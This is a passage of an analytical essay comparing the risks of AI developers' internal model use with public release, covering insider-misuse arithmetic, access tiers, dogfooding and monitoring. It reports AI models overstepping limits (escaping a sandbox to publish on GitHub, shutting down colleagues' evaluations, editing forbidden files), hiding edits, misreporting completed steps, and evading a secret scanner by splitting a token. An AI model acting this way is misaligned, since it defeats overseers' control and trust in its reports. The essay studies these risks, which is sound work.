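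Narayanan and Kapoor support open models because they spread power among many people and give defenders better tools. Some of a downloaded model's dangerous abilities may also matter less over time, because security improves while the model stays the same. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, open release might be how it gets out. For a model that dangerous, the severity of the worst outcome and the impossibility of a recall both count against release.

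### How much a billion users weigh

A rough calculation shows how much the number of users matters. The expected harm from a model is

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of that harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has one billion public users and 5,000 internal ones, and that each user has the same chance of causing harm in a given year. Public users would then cause 200,000 times as many harmful events as internal users, so the average internal event would have to be 200,000 times as severe for the total harm to be equal. If the average public incident costs $10,000, the average internal one would have to cost $2 billion. One billion public users is a realistic figure, since OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, which would raise the ratio to about 240,000.

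The first correction to the calculation is to include agents, because they now do much of the work. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on a single internal platform, far more than the 5,000 people in the example. If each of a billion weekly users uses the model for an hour a week, about 6 million are using it at any given moment, or about 200 times the number of Anthropic's agents. Counting simultaneous use instead of people reduces the ratio from 200,000 to about 200.

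Staff numbers could become even less informative. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

But customers run agents too, so a fair comparison should include theirs. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people and reported that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If everyone in that sample did so, they would use it for 4.7 million hours a week. Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents would work about 5 million hours a week if they ran day and night.

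A sample of one company's customers would therefore almost match its internal platform, and the full customer base must be larger. The comparison is crude, because one person can run several agents at once and 30,000 may be a peak figure. It suggests that public use of agents is still greater than internal use, though by much less than one would expect from the number of people.

Public agents are also likely to spread into more kinds of work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. As agents move into medicine, finance and industry, the same mistake could do more damage.

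The comparison should also account for the wider permissions of internal agents. If public use causes 200 times as many incidents, internal use is still the greater danger if its average incident is more than 200 times as severe. That is easy to imagine for an agent that can alter a model on which millions of people depend.

However, the extra severity applies only to agents that have such access. If one in a hundred of the 30,000 agents can change the training code, only 300 matter here, and the ratio goes back up to 20,000. The number of agents that can reach critical systems is therefore a more useful guide to the risk inside a company than the total number it runs.

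The last correction concerns flaws that all copies of a model share. Suppose each of a billion users has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 will occur every year. If they all come from one shared flaw, almost every year will have none, but once in a million years, on average, the model will fail for all billion users. Both cases average 1,000 failures a year, but the worst year is about a million times worse with the shared flaw.

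Sharing a flaw thus raises the stakes even when it leaves the expected number of failures the same. It may also raise the expected harm, because simultaneous failures are harder to deal with. A hospital whose system fails can send its patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital's system fails on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a misbehaving agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data, although they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself.

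This correction mostly favours the view that public release is more dangerous, because a flaw can affect far more people outside the company than inside it. But internal copies share flaws too. If the same model writes a piece of code, reviews it and monitors the other agents, it may miss the same mistake at every step. The mistake could then end up in the next model and reach every customer. Such a disaster would need both internal use to create the flaw and public release to spread it, so it makes little sense to blame only one.

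### Where scale matters and where it does not

Public release clearly accounts for most of the harm that many people cause or suffer separately, such as fraud, data theft, bad medical advice and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. It also accounts for most of the gradual social harm, such as job losses, inequality and declining trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. A few thousand employees could hardly cause as much of either kind of harm by using a model themselves.

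The number of users matters for a different reason when one person could cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. If one person in a million wants to do so, a billion users would include about 1,000 such people. The chance that a staff of 5,000 includes one is about one in 200. If public safeguards stopped 99.9% of the attempts, about one of the 1,000 people would still get past them.

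An employee with a stronger model and no refusals would be more dangerous than any single customer, and a foreign government might recruit such an employee. But once a public model can give real help with such a weapon, releasing it could lead to an outcome as bad as internal misuse could, and with a higher probability. For this kind of harm, it is therefore hard to defend the claim that internal use carries the highest stakes, unless the public model lacks the dangerous ability or has exceptionally good safeguards.

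The number of users hardly matters when a harm requires access that customers do not have. A billion customers who cannot change the training code add nothing to the risk that someone who can will corrupt the next model. Wider release would even reduce the risk that a small group uses exclusive access to seize power.

It is less clear whether public release or internal use carries the greater risk of losing control of AI. An open-weight model that was good at AI research would let other organisations automate their own research, perhaps with fewer precautions than the original developer took. But this would require a great deal of computing power, so only a small share of those who downloaded the model could try it. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. If companies do hold these models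 back, the risk of losing control through automated research will still come mostly from developers' internal use, however many people use their other products.

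## The view that a few trusted, expert staff keep internal use low-risk

Many industries test dangerous products on closed premises, with trained staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical in which General Motors lets employees drive overpowered trucks around an enclosed arena, where they might hurt themselves but nobody else. One can argue similarly that it should be safe for an AI developer to give its staff models that it would not give to strangers. The staff are few, the company has vetted them, and they understand the technology. Their contracts forbid misuse, the company monitors what they do, and they can shut a model down as soon as something goes wrong.

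No major developer seems to have made this argument in full, but parts of it appear in developers' documents. Anthropic gives some users models without classifiers, the programs that block dangerous answers. It first checks by hand that their organisation is legitimate, that they follow its policies and that they keep information secure. These checks seem designed for customers, but the reasoning that trust in the user can replace a safeguard on the model would apply equally to staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among its safeguards, so it relies partly on its staff to notice when a model behaves oddly.

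Developers do not claim that every insider is trustworthy. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Its security standard for the riskiest models of the time no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. As Delaney and colleagues point out, Anthropic explained in 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made so far. They also quote OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. These documents support treating trust in staff as one safeguard among several.

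### How much a small staff helps

Suppose that each person with access has the same small probability *q* of misusing it, and that *N* people have access. If they act independently, the probability that none of them misuses it is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so

probability of at least one misuser = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If one person in 10,000 would misuse access and 3,000 people have it, the chance that at least one of them would misuse it is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate of serious misuse at an AI company. But a group made up almost entirely of honest people can still have a substantial chance of including a dishonest one.

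Staff turnover increases the number of people who have had access. If the company replaces 600 of the 3,000 people each year, that number reaches 6,000 after five years, and the probability rises to 45%. Limiting access to 100 people lowers it to about 1%. The risk therefore depends more on how many people can use a company's least restricted models than on how many people it employs.

The number of people with internal access can be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, while the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off. Most were contractors who could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 risk report and acknowledged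 that in February it had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

The episode also gives a rough check on the one-in-10,000 figure. At that rate, about five of the 50,000 people would have misused their access, and there would be less than a 1% chance that none did. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the problem. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

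This suggests that one in 10,000 may be too high for people who would use a model to seek a biological weapon. But the review could easily have missed someone. Red-teaming is an ideal cover for a person who wants dangerous answers, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Contractors who didn't know the filters were off may also never have tried. The review covered only biological misuse, and an insider might prefer to steal secrets or break into computers.

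### What vetting can miss

Outside vendors had screened the contractors. Anthropic found that many vendors could not have stopped even the less capable would-be weapon makers it plans for. Full-time employees usually go through a more careful hiring process, but a background check can only find problems that already exist when it is done.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* recounts that he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he started while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, so he may have had no motive to take the files when Google hired him.

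He also hid what he was doing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting a company he had founded. The theft did not require great skill. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge, in a later ruling, called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

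In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret counts and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release.

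Contracts and laws probably won't deter every insider. Each trade-secret count against Ding carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard range for his sentence was zero to six months, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it was too low. A short sentence and a ruined career would deter most employees from casual misuse, but probably not someone who planned to leave the country or believed the cause was worth it. Delaney and colleagues list grievances, ideology and work for a foreign government among the motives a developer should worry about, and they think even world-class vetting would miss some foreign agents.

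The Ding case is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse, because he took technical files for business purposes and did not use a model to attack anyone. Far more people would steal from an employer than would help kill strangers.

### Expertise, monitoring and the off switch

Expertise helps when an accident happens in front of someone who is paying attention. A machine-learning engineer is more likely than an ordinary customer to notice that a model has invented a result or disabled a test. OpenAI, for instance, paused its long-running model after failures came to light during staff use.

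The same knowledge makes deliberate misuse easier. Delaney and colleagues measure an insider's means by adding the person's own skills and resources to the extra help the internal model provides. An engineer who can spot a subtle change to training data can also make one, and may know which changes reviewers tend to skip. This expertise matters less for biological weapons, because most AI engineers know little about virology. In that field, an engineer with a helpful-only model would be in much the same position as any other educated person with that model.

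Monitoring should catch insiders whom vetting misses. But on Anthropic's feedback platforms, the setting that turned off the bioweapon filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so the reviewers who were supposed to examine suspicious requests never received any. Anthropic later had to search the raw transcripts to find such requests.

A second incident on the same platforms shows that a company can contain a problem quickly once it knows about it, but may take weeks to discover it. A few contractors used a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters for biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the problem within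 90 minutes, and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not take any model weights or reach customers' data.

Staff may be able to stop a system at once, but that helps only after someone notices a problem. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the first of several incidents in the company's model tests went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts Anthropic's assurance that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because models in those tests had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents.

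Outside testers can find such gaps before they do harm. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal security and agent monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. His results are a reason to test the monitoring regularly rather than assume it works.

### Users who are not people

The argument about trusted staff depends on the users being people. Agents now account for much internal use, and vetting the employee who starts an agent gives no information about what the agent will do.

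A loyal employee can still start an agent that causes harm. According to a *Transformer* article, a model is more likely to misbehave by trying too hard to follow orders than by wishing people ill. The article also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints.

Most of the other premises fail for agents too. An agent can't be deterred by the threat of losing a career or going to prison. The nearest equivalent to a background check is a test of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's deliberately misaligned "Hacker-Opus" passed such tests. If an agent has bad goals, expertise makes it better at pursuing them. Monitoring and the ability to shut the system down still help, but they have to work as fast as the agents do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report includes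 a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

The calculation for staff also doesn't apply to copies of a model, because it assumes that users are independent, and copies share the model's flaws. The probability that at least one of 3,000 copies is misaligned is roughly the probability that the model is misaligned, and running fewer copies would barely change it. Fewer copies couldn't do damage as quickly, but there might be no honest copy to report the others.

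Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Transformer* that an internal AI accident is like a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight, rather than a crash in a closed arena. Trusted, expert staff make such an accident less likely, but they cannot do much about a fault in the model itself, just as a good test pilot cannot do much about a fault in the aircraft.

### Access tiers and second signatures

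Defenders of the argument can reply that a company need not trust all its staff equally. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on what people need for their work, possibly with security clearance for the highest tier. Most staff could use a version with ordinary safeguards, a small team could use helpful-only versions, and even fewer people could alter or copy the weights.

In the illustrative calculation, a tier of 100 people has a 1% chance of including a misuser. If better vetting also removed nine out of ten potential misusers, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Requiring a second person's approval could help even more. If one of the 3,000 employees wanted to misuse the model and needed approval from a randomly chosen colleague, the chance that the colleague would go along with it would be one in 10,000. The overall probability of misuse would fall from 26% to about one in 40,000.

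Real companies will not get such a large reduction. A foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the few people in the highest tier, and could pressure both the person making a request and the colleague who approves it. A busy colleague might also approve a request without understanding it. And a company can require two signatures for copying weights or switching off a filter, but it would be impractical to require them for every question employees ask a model.

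Logging has to cover those everyday questions, because a request that looks harmless may be part of an attack that takes weeks. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect such patterns across requests. The same method should work for requests from staff, if nobody has turned off the logs.

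The other reply is that misuse by the public is a much bigger problem than misuse by staff. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware sellers and state propaganda institutions. One group built a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, and others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. A billion users will include far more such people than a few thousand staff, even before vetting lowers the rate among staff.

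This reply is convincing for misuse that a public model makes possible, but less so when staff have a model that can do much more than any the public can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and does not plan to release it. The public cannot misuse Model 2 unless someone steals it or gives them access, so the risk of its misuse depends almost entirely on Anthropic's own people and controls.

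### What a developer would have to show

In their guide to risk reports, Delaney and colleagues describe evidence that could let others check the claim that trusted staff keep risk low. They first ask how much the internal model adds to what an insider could do anyway. If it adds almost nothing, it matters less who has access. To measure what the model adds, a developer could run controlled experiments comparing it with public models on work related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The developer should also report whether the model refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff.

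The developer should describe its background checks for high-risk jobs, how it deals with employees who cause concern, and how many it has flagged. It should also report violations of security rules, even if nobody meant any harm. A low number of flags is reassuring only if the developer is good at spotting employees who cause concern, since a developer that never looked would also report a low number.

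Delaney and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors are in each access tier, and separately how many can use models with reduced filters. The tiers should distinguish between sending requests to a model, retraining it and handling its weights, and should cover retired models that are still highly capable. Developers should also say whether they log every interaction and search the logs for unusual patterns. They should test their defences against an insider who has help from a foreign intelligence service, train staff to recognise attempts to manipulate or coerce them, and give staff a confidential way to report such attempts.

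This list is demanding, but even its simplest item, counting everyone with access to models with reduced filters, would have given a company a good chance of finding the lapse involving the 50,000 contractors in less than eleven months.

Delaney and colleagues recommend giving most of this evidence to regulators in confidence, because publishing details of the defences would help a malicious insider get around them. That is sensible, but the public then cannot judge whether a company's trust in its staff is justified. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and what tiers of access exist. These details would give away little, and outsiders would at least know roughly how large the trusted group is.

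### The people who run the controls

Even at a company that meets all these standards, senior executives may be able to grant themselves exceptions, choose who approves their requests or order someone to turn off the logs. Employees can refuse, but that safeguard depends on whom the executives have hired. In the scenario where a few people with sole access to the model stage a coup, they restrict it to a small, loyal group as part of their plan.

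Only people whom the executives do not control can check them. Stix and colleagues propose an oversight board for internal deployment, which would help if it were independent. Anthropic already has a broadly similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but did not do so for the August report.

Relying on a few trusted staff therefore works best against casual misuse, such as a curious employee testing a model's limits or a petty criminal whom the hiring process would screen out. With narrow access tiers, complete logs and a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions, it also offers some protection against a determined employee acting alone. It offers much less against state-backed spies, and very little against misaligned agents or a company's own leaders. The argument that internal use carries the highest stakes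 depends mainly on those last two threats, so having trustworthy staff reduces the expected harm but does little to limit the worst case.

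## The view that internal use before release is a safety benefit

Trustworthy staff may discover a fault in a model before the public does, even if they cannot prevent it. Software companies often have employees use a product before customers get it, a practice known as dogfooding. When an AI company does this with a frontier model, it can watch the model do real work for weeks, read the full record of each session and retrain the model if something goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues describe the internal period partly as a time for safety testing and improvement before a possible release. On this view, finding faults through internal use may cause some harm inside the company but prevents much more outside it.

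### Why use finds what tests miss

Dogfooding is most useful for rare faults. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its sessions, and a developer examines *n* independent sessions, then

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's test results, indicates how small that share can be. Early versions of the model sometimes broke a rule and then hid the fact. Anthropic's monitors found clear cases of this in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. The company's standard automated audit runs 2,300 simulated sessions, so at a rate of one in a million it would have about a 0.2% chance of finding at least one case. It would need about 3 million sessions to have a 95% chance. Judging by the share of sessions that Anthropic's monitors flag, its busiest internal platform now runs that many in less than half a day.

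The calculation slightly understates the value of tests, because auditors design their scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, which should make it more common than in ordinary work. It also assumes that someone recognises the fault when it appears. But real work has another advantage because it doesn't look like a test. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its main set of behavioural tests, about 29% of the transcripts showed signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

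### OpenAI's long-running model

The fullest public example of internal use before release as a safety measure is a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The persistence that helped with mathematics also caused trouble when the model reached the limits of its sandbox, an isolated computer that restricts what a model can do. Earlier models stopped at those limits and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way out.

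In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions are to post results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then using that weakness to get out and publish the result.

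In another task, the model tried to get other systems' successful solutions, which it could not see, from the computers running the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and had its program reassemble them while running, so the whole token never reached the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable alone, and OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rely on approving or blocking one action at a time.

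OpenAI says it found these problems because access was limited and monitored, though it does not say who or what first noticed them. Neither failure was well hidden. The first was on a public website, and in the second the model wrote, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was getting around the scanner.

The company then paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, after finding that its models tended to forget them. It also built a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. Users also got better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

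To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. Others might have rated some of it as more serious. In one case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

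This is good evidence that a developer can use a trial period to find faults that earlier tests missed and fix at least some of them before more people get access. It is weaker evidence that only staff use could have found them, since the GitHub upload happened during an evaluation. A replay is also a limited check because it covers failures the company already knows about.

Transformer reports that OpenAI apparently took at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident. If so, the company already knew about it when it announced the model's mathematical result in May, but did not mention any misbehaviour then. Other developers were also building agents that work for long periods and could have used the warning.

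No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own work. The comment also suggests why a company in a closer race might hesitate to do the same, since withdrawing a model slows work more when staff find it more useful.

### A release that OpenAI called off

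In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name.

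The faults seem to have come partly from an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions, much as it had with the long-running model.

This case supports the safety argument more directly than the earlier one, because the company gave up a launch and spared its customers a worse model. But a company can still use a model internally after shelving its release. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which suggests a lower bar for models that stay inside. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* critiques the approach that OpenAI set out in 2025. One commenter on that critique thinks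 OpenAI is reserving the right to keep using models it knows to be misaligned, with restricted access and other controls, for useful safety research.

That may be a reasonable plan if the controls work, but a developer's decision not to release a model can leave the riskier model where it has the deepest access. In the same month, OpenAI stopped tool use by its most powerful models after a different model got around its internet restrictions, so staff may temporarily have had little chance to use GPT-6.1 Astra as an agent.

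### Anthropic's 24-hour check

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its long-running model had failed, whereas Anthropic looked for problems with Mythos Preview before most of its staff could use it. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time it kept the model out of agent tools such as Claude Code for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this review an important detail that others had overlooked.

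During those 24 hours, specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' internal workings ran about a dozen checks. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, and looked for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure.

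The team found no evidence that the model consistently pursued goals of its own, but it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. Research leaders reviewed the results and allowed internal use to begin.

The model's worst behaviour appeared only after internal use began. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that anyone at the company was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published an employee's technical material on GitHub against that person's wishes. It also found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and made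 sure the edits would not appear in the project's history.

Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these early versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and it calls the surprise "a concerning precedent". It gives several reasons why the 24-hour check missed the danger. Its automated auditor has difficulty simulating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. The short deadline drew attention to the most obvious failures. Limiting access to a few people also conflicted with exposing the model to the variety of work it would later be given.

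That last reason makes it hard for dogfooding to be both safe and informative. A small trial limits the damage but will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million sessions. Extending the trial to the whole company will find the fault sooner, but only after it has happened on the company's real systems.

Anthropic used what it learned to adjust the model's training several times. It saw no misbehaviour as severe from the final version, although that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. It also warned its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that would be hard to reverse. The partners therefore got a better model and a more realistic account of its faults. However, Anthropic had shared some early versions with external pilot users.

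### Finding faults through failures

Apollo Research objects that developers may learn a system's abilities through dogfooding rather than comprehensive scientific evaluation. By then the system may already have deep access to the company's code and infrastructure, so the company may discover what it can do through an accident. In the Mythos incidents, for example, Anthropic learned that the model might shut down running evaluations when the researcher's colleagues lost theirs.

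Losing evaluations is a nuisance, but a company can run them again. The objection is stronger when the model is helping to build its successor. If the model corrupts training data, the developer may not notice until the data has gone into the next model, or may never notice. The developer then has no minor first failure to learn from, and early discovery is much less valuable.

Internal use is also more likely to reveal obvious faults than hidden ones. OpenAI's model openly stated that it was getting around the scanner. Anthropic reports that the attempts to bypass restrictions that its monitors detected were never subtle and often ineffective. The rare cover-ups are an exception, but even those did not escape Anthropic's notice. A scheming model would behave well among staff for as long as it expected them to be watching. A trial period without incidents is therefore much better evidence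 against clumsiness and excessive zeal than against hidden goals, on which the argument for the highest stakes largely depends.

### When early discovery comes too late

Internal use before release is supposed to keep a model's faults away from the public. That works if the harm falls on the people using the model, as with bad advice or broken code, but not if the model itself reaches the outside world, because the developer then discovers the fault only as the harm happens.

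What happened after the GitHub upload illustrates this. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. While another company was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, the model came across the submission, built on it and credited it. No one was worse off, because the upload contained a useful training technique. But closing the page would have been just as ineffective if the upload had contained a password, a way to break into widely used software or a customer's data.

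Anthropic had a similar incident that could have been more serious. In a test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the break-in by its models at Hugging Face was still the clearest case in which a developer learned from an incident that harmed an outside organisation.

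This objection counts against treating internal trials as harmless, but not against holding them, because a model released straight to the public could have done the same things many more times. For models with strong hacking skills, a developer has to take as much care over the first internal session as over a release.

### What staff do not run into

AI company employees are mostly technical people who use models for programming and research. They are a good sample of the people who will run coding agents, but not of other users. A programmer who asks a model to fix a training script will rarely learn how it responds to a lonely teenager or a patient who has misunderstood a diagnosis.

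Anthropic treated these conversational risks as less relevant for Mythos Preview because few people would have access to the model, and it put its tests of users' wellbeing and political bias in an appendix. That made sense for a model it was giving to cybersecurity partners. If a company later released such a model to everyone, it would have learned little about these risks from months of use by its engineers.

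The objection is much weaker for reckless behaviour by agents. This behaviour appears in long sessions on networked computers, which is how AI companies use their own models. Small trials with Anthropic's outside partners revealed no serious incidents, while internal use revealed a few dozen. The comparison is uneven because staff used the model far more, but it suggests that internal use is a good way to find this kind of fault.

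A developer can also involve outsiders without a general release by giving access to independent testers or to customers in different professions. Internal use partly replaces the outside scrutiny that an unreleased model lacks, but the company still decides what counts as a fault.

### Early release as the rival safety step

An older, opposing safety argument is that developers should release models early and in small steps, so that each step increases danger only modestly and the public, other researchers and the developer can learn from real use before the next one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. On this view, a long period of secret internal use is itself a risk, because the world then faces a large jump in ability all at once.

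OpenAI's history with the idea is disputed. In 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. Fortune (2025) reports that many critics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, later accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. Whether withholding GPT-2 was excessive caution or sensible gradual release, the model was weak enough that a mistake in either direction would have done little harm.

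By 2026 OpenAI was using the term "iterative deployment" differently. It said its experience with a long-running model reinforced "the value of iterative deployment", although the public never had access to that model. In this version, a few staff use the model first, then the company pauses access, improves the safeguards and restores limited staff access. Wider access is meant to follow. The company still learns from use, but outsiders no longer take part in the early steps and learn only what the company chooses to publish.

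There are good reasons for the change. Early release is safe only if the first failures are small and defenders learn at least as fast as attackers. We can't safely assume either for a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose a compromise between the two approaches by giving the model early only to selected partners with a defensive use for it.

Gradual public release still seems the better policy for ordinary models, whose faults depend on how varied their users are. A small initial trial makes more sense for models whose first serious failure could be a break-in. For those models, the argument for early release becomes an argument for early disclosure, so that others can prepare for abilities they cannot yet use. A ten-week delay in disclosure gives them less time to prepare.

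### Whether the checks come first

Both sides can agree that a developer learns from watching a model at work. Internal use is a safety step only if the company sets up tests and monitoring before most staff and their agents get the model, rather than after something has gone wrong.

Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers test for scheming before internal use and share a system card with selected staff and government agencies at that stage. Whenever a company internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, Delaney and colleagues want it to argue in writing that the model is safe. Anthropic would then have had to state what its 24-hour check had left untested and limit the model's permissions accordingly, though such a document would not have predicted the Mythos incidents.

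Some checks also capture some of the realism of staff use without giving the model the same access. Anthropic replayed a week's requests and OpenAI replayed earlier failures, so a model could respond to real situations without affecting anyone's work. OpenAI notes that a model may not repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, because its responses vary and the company cannot reconstruct every situation exactly. But a developer can run many replays before it gives staff access, and can then begin live use with read-only permissions and a monitor that can stop the session.

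A model may do damage before staff begin to use it. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, because those incidents arose much earlier in development. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's coding agents, but that monitoring did not cover the tests in which the Hugging Face incident happened. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model line that summer, is given tools in training or evaluation. For models as strong as Astra, the rule also covers all other work with tools, including ordinary work for staff.

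## How far unreleased models run ahead, and what the public does not see

While a developer tests a new model internally, its staff have a better one than anyone outside can use. This lead matters most to fears about misuse, because an employee who misused a far more capable model would face defenders who have only public models. The danger is greater if the defenders don't know about the lead, since they can't prepare for abilities they have never heard of.

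### How long the lead lasts

The easiest measure of a lead is the time from the start of internal use to public release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before the launch in March 2023. Meanwhile, the best OpenAI model the public could use was GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. That gap was shorter than GPT-4's, but most people still could not use the model after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited it to a group of more than 40 organisations. The article also suggested that rivals would need six to 18 months to match the model, so everyone else might have had to wait until as late as October 2027 for something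 as good.

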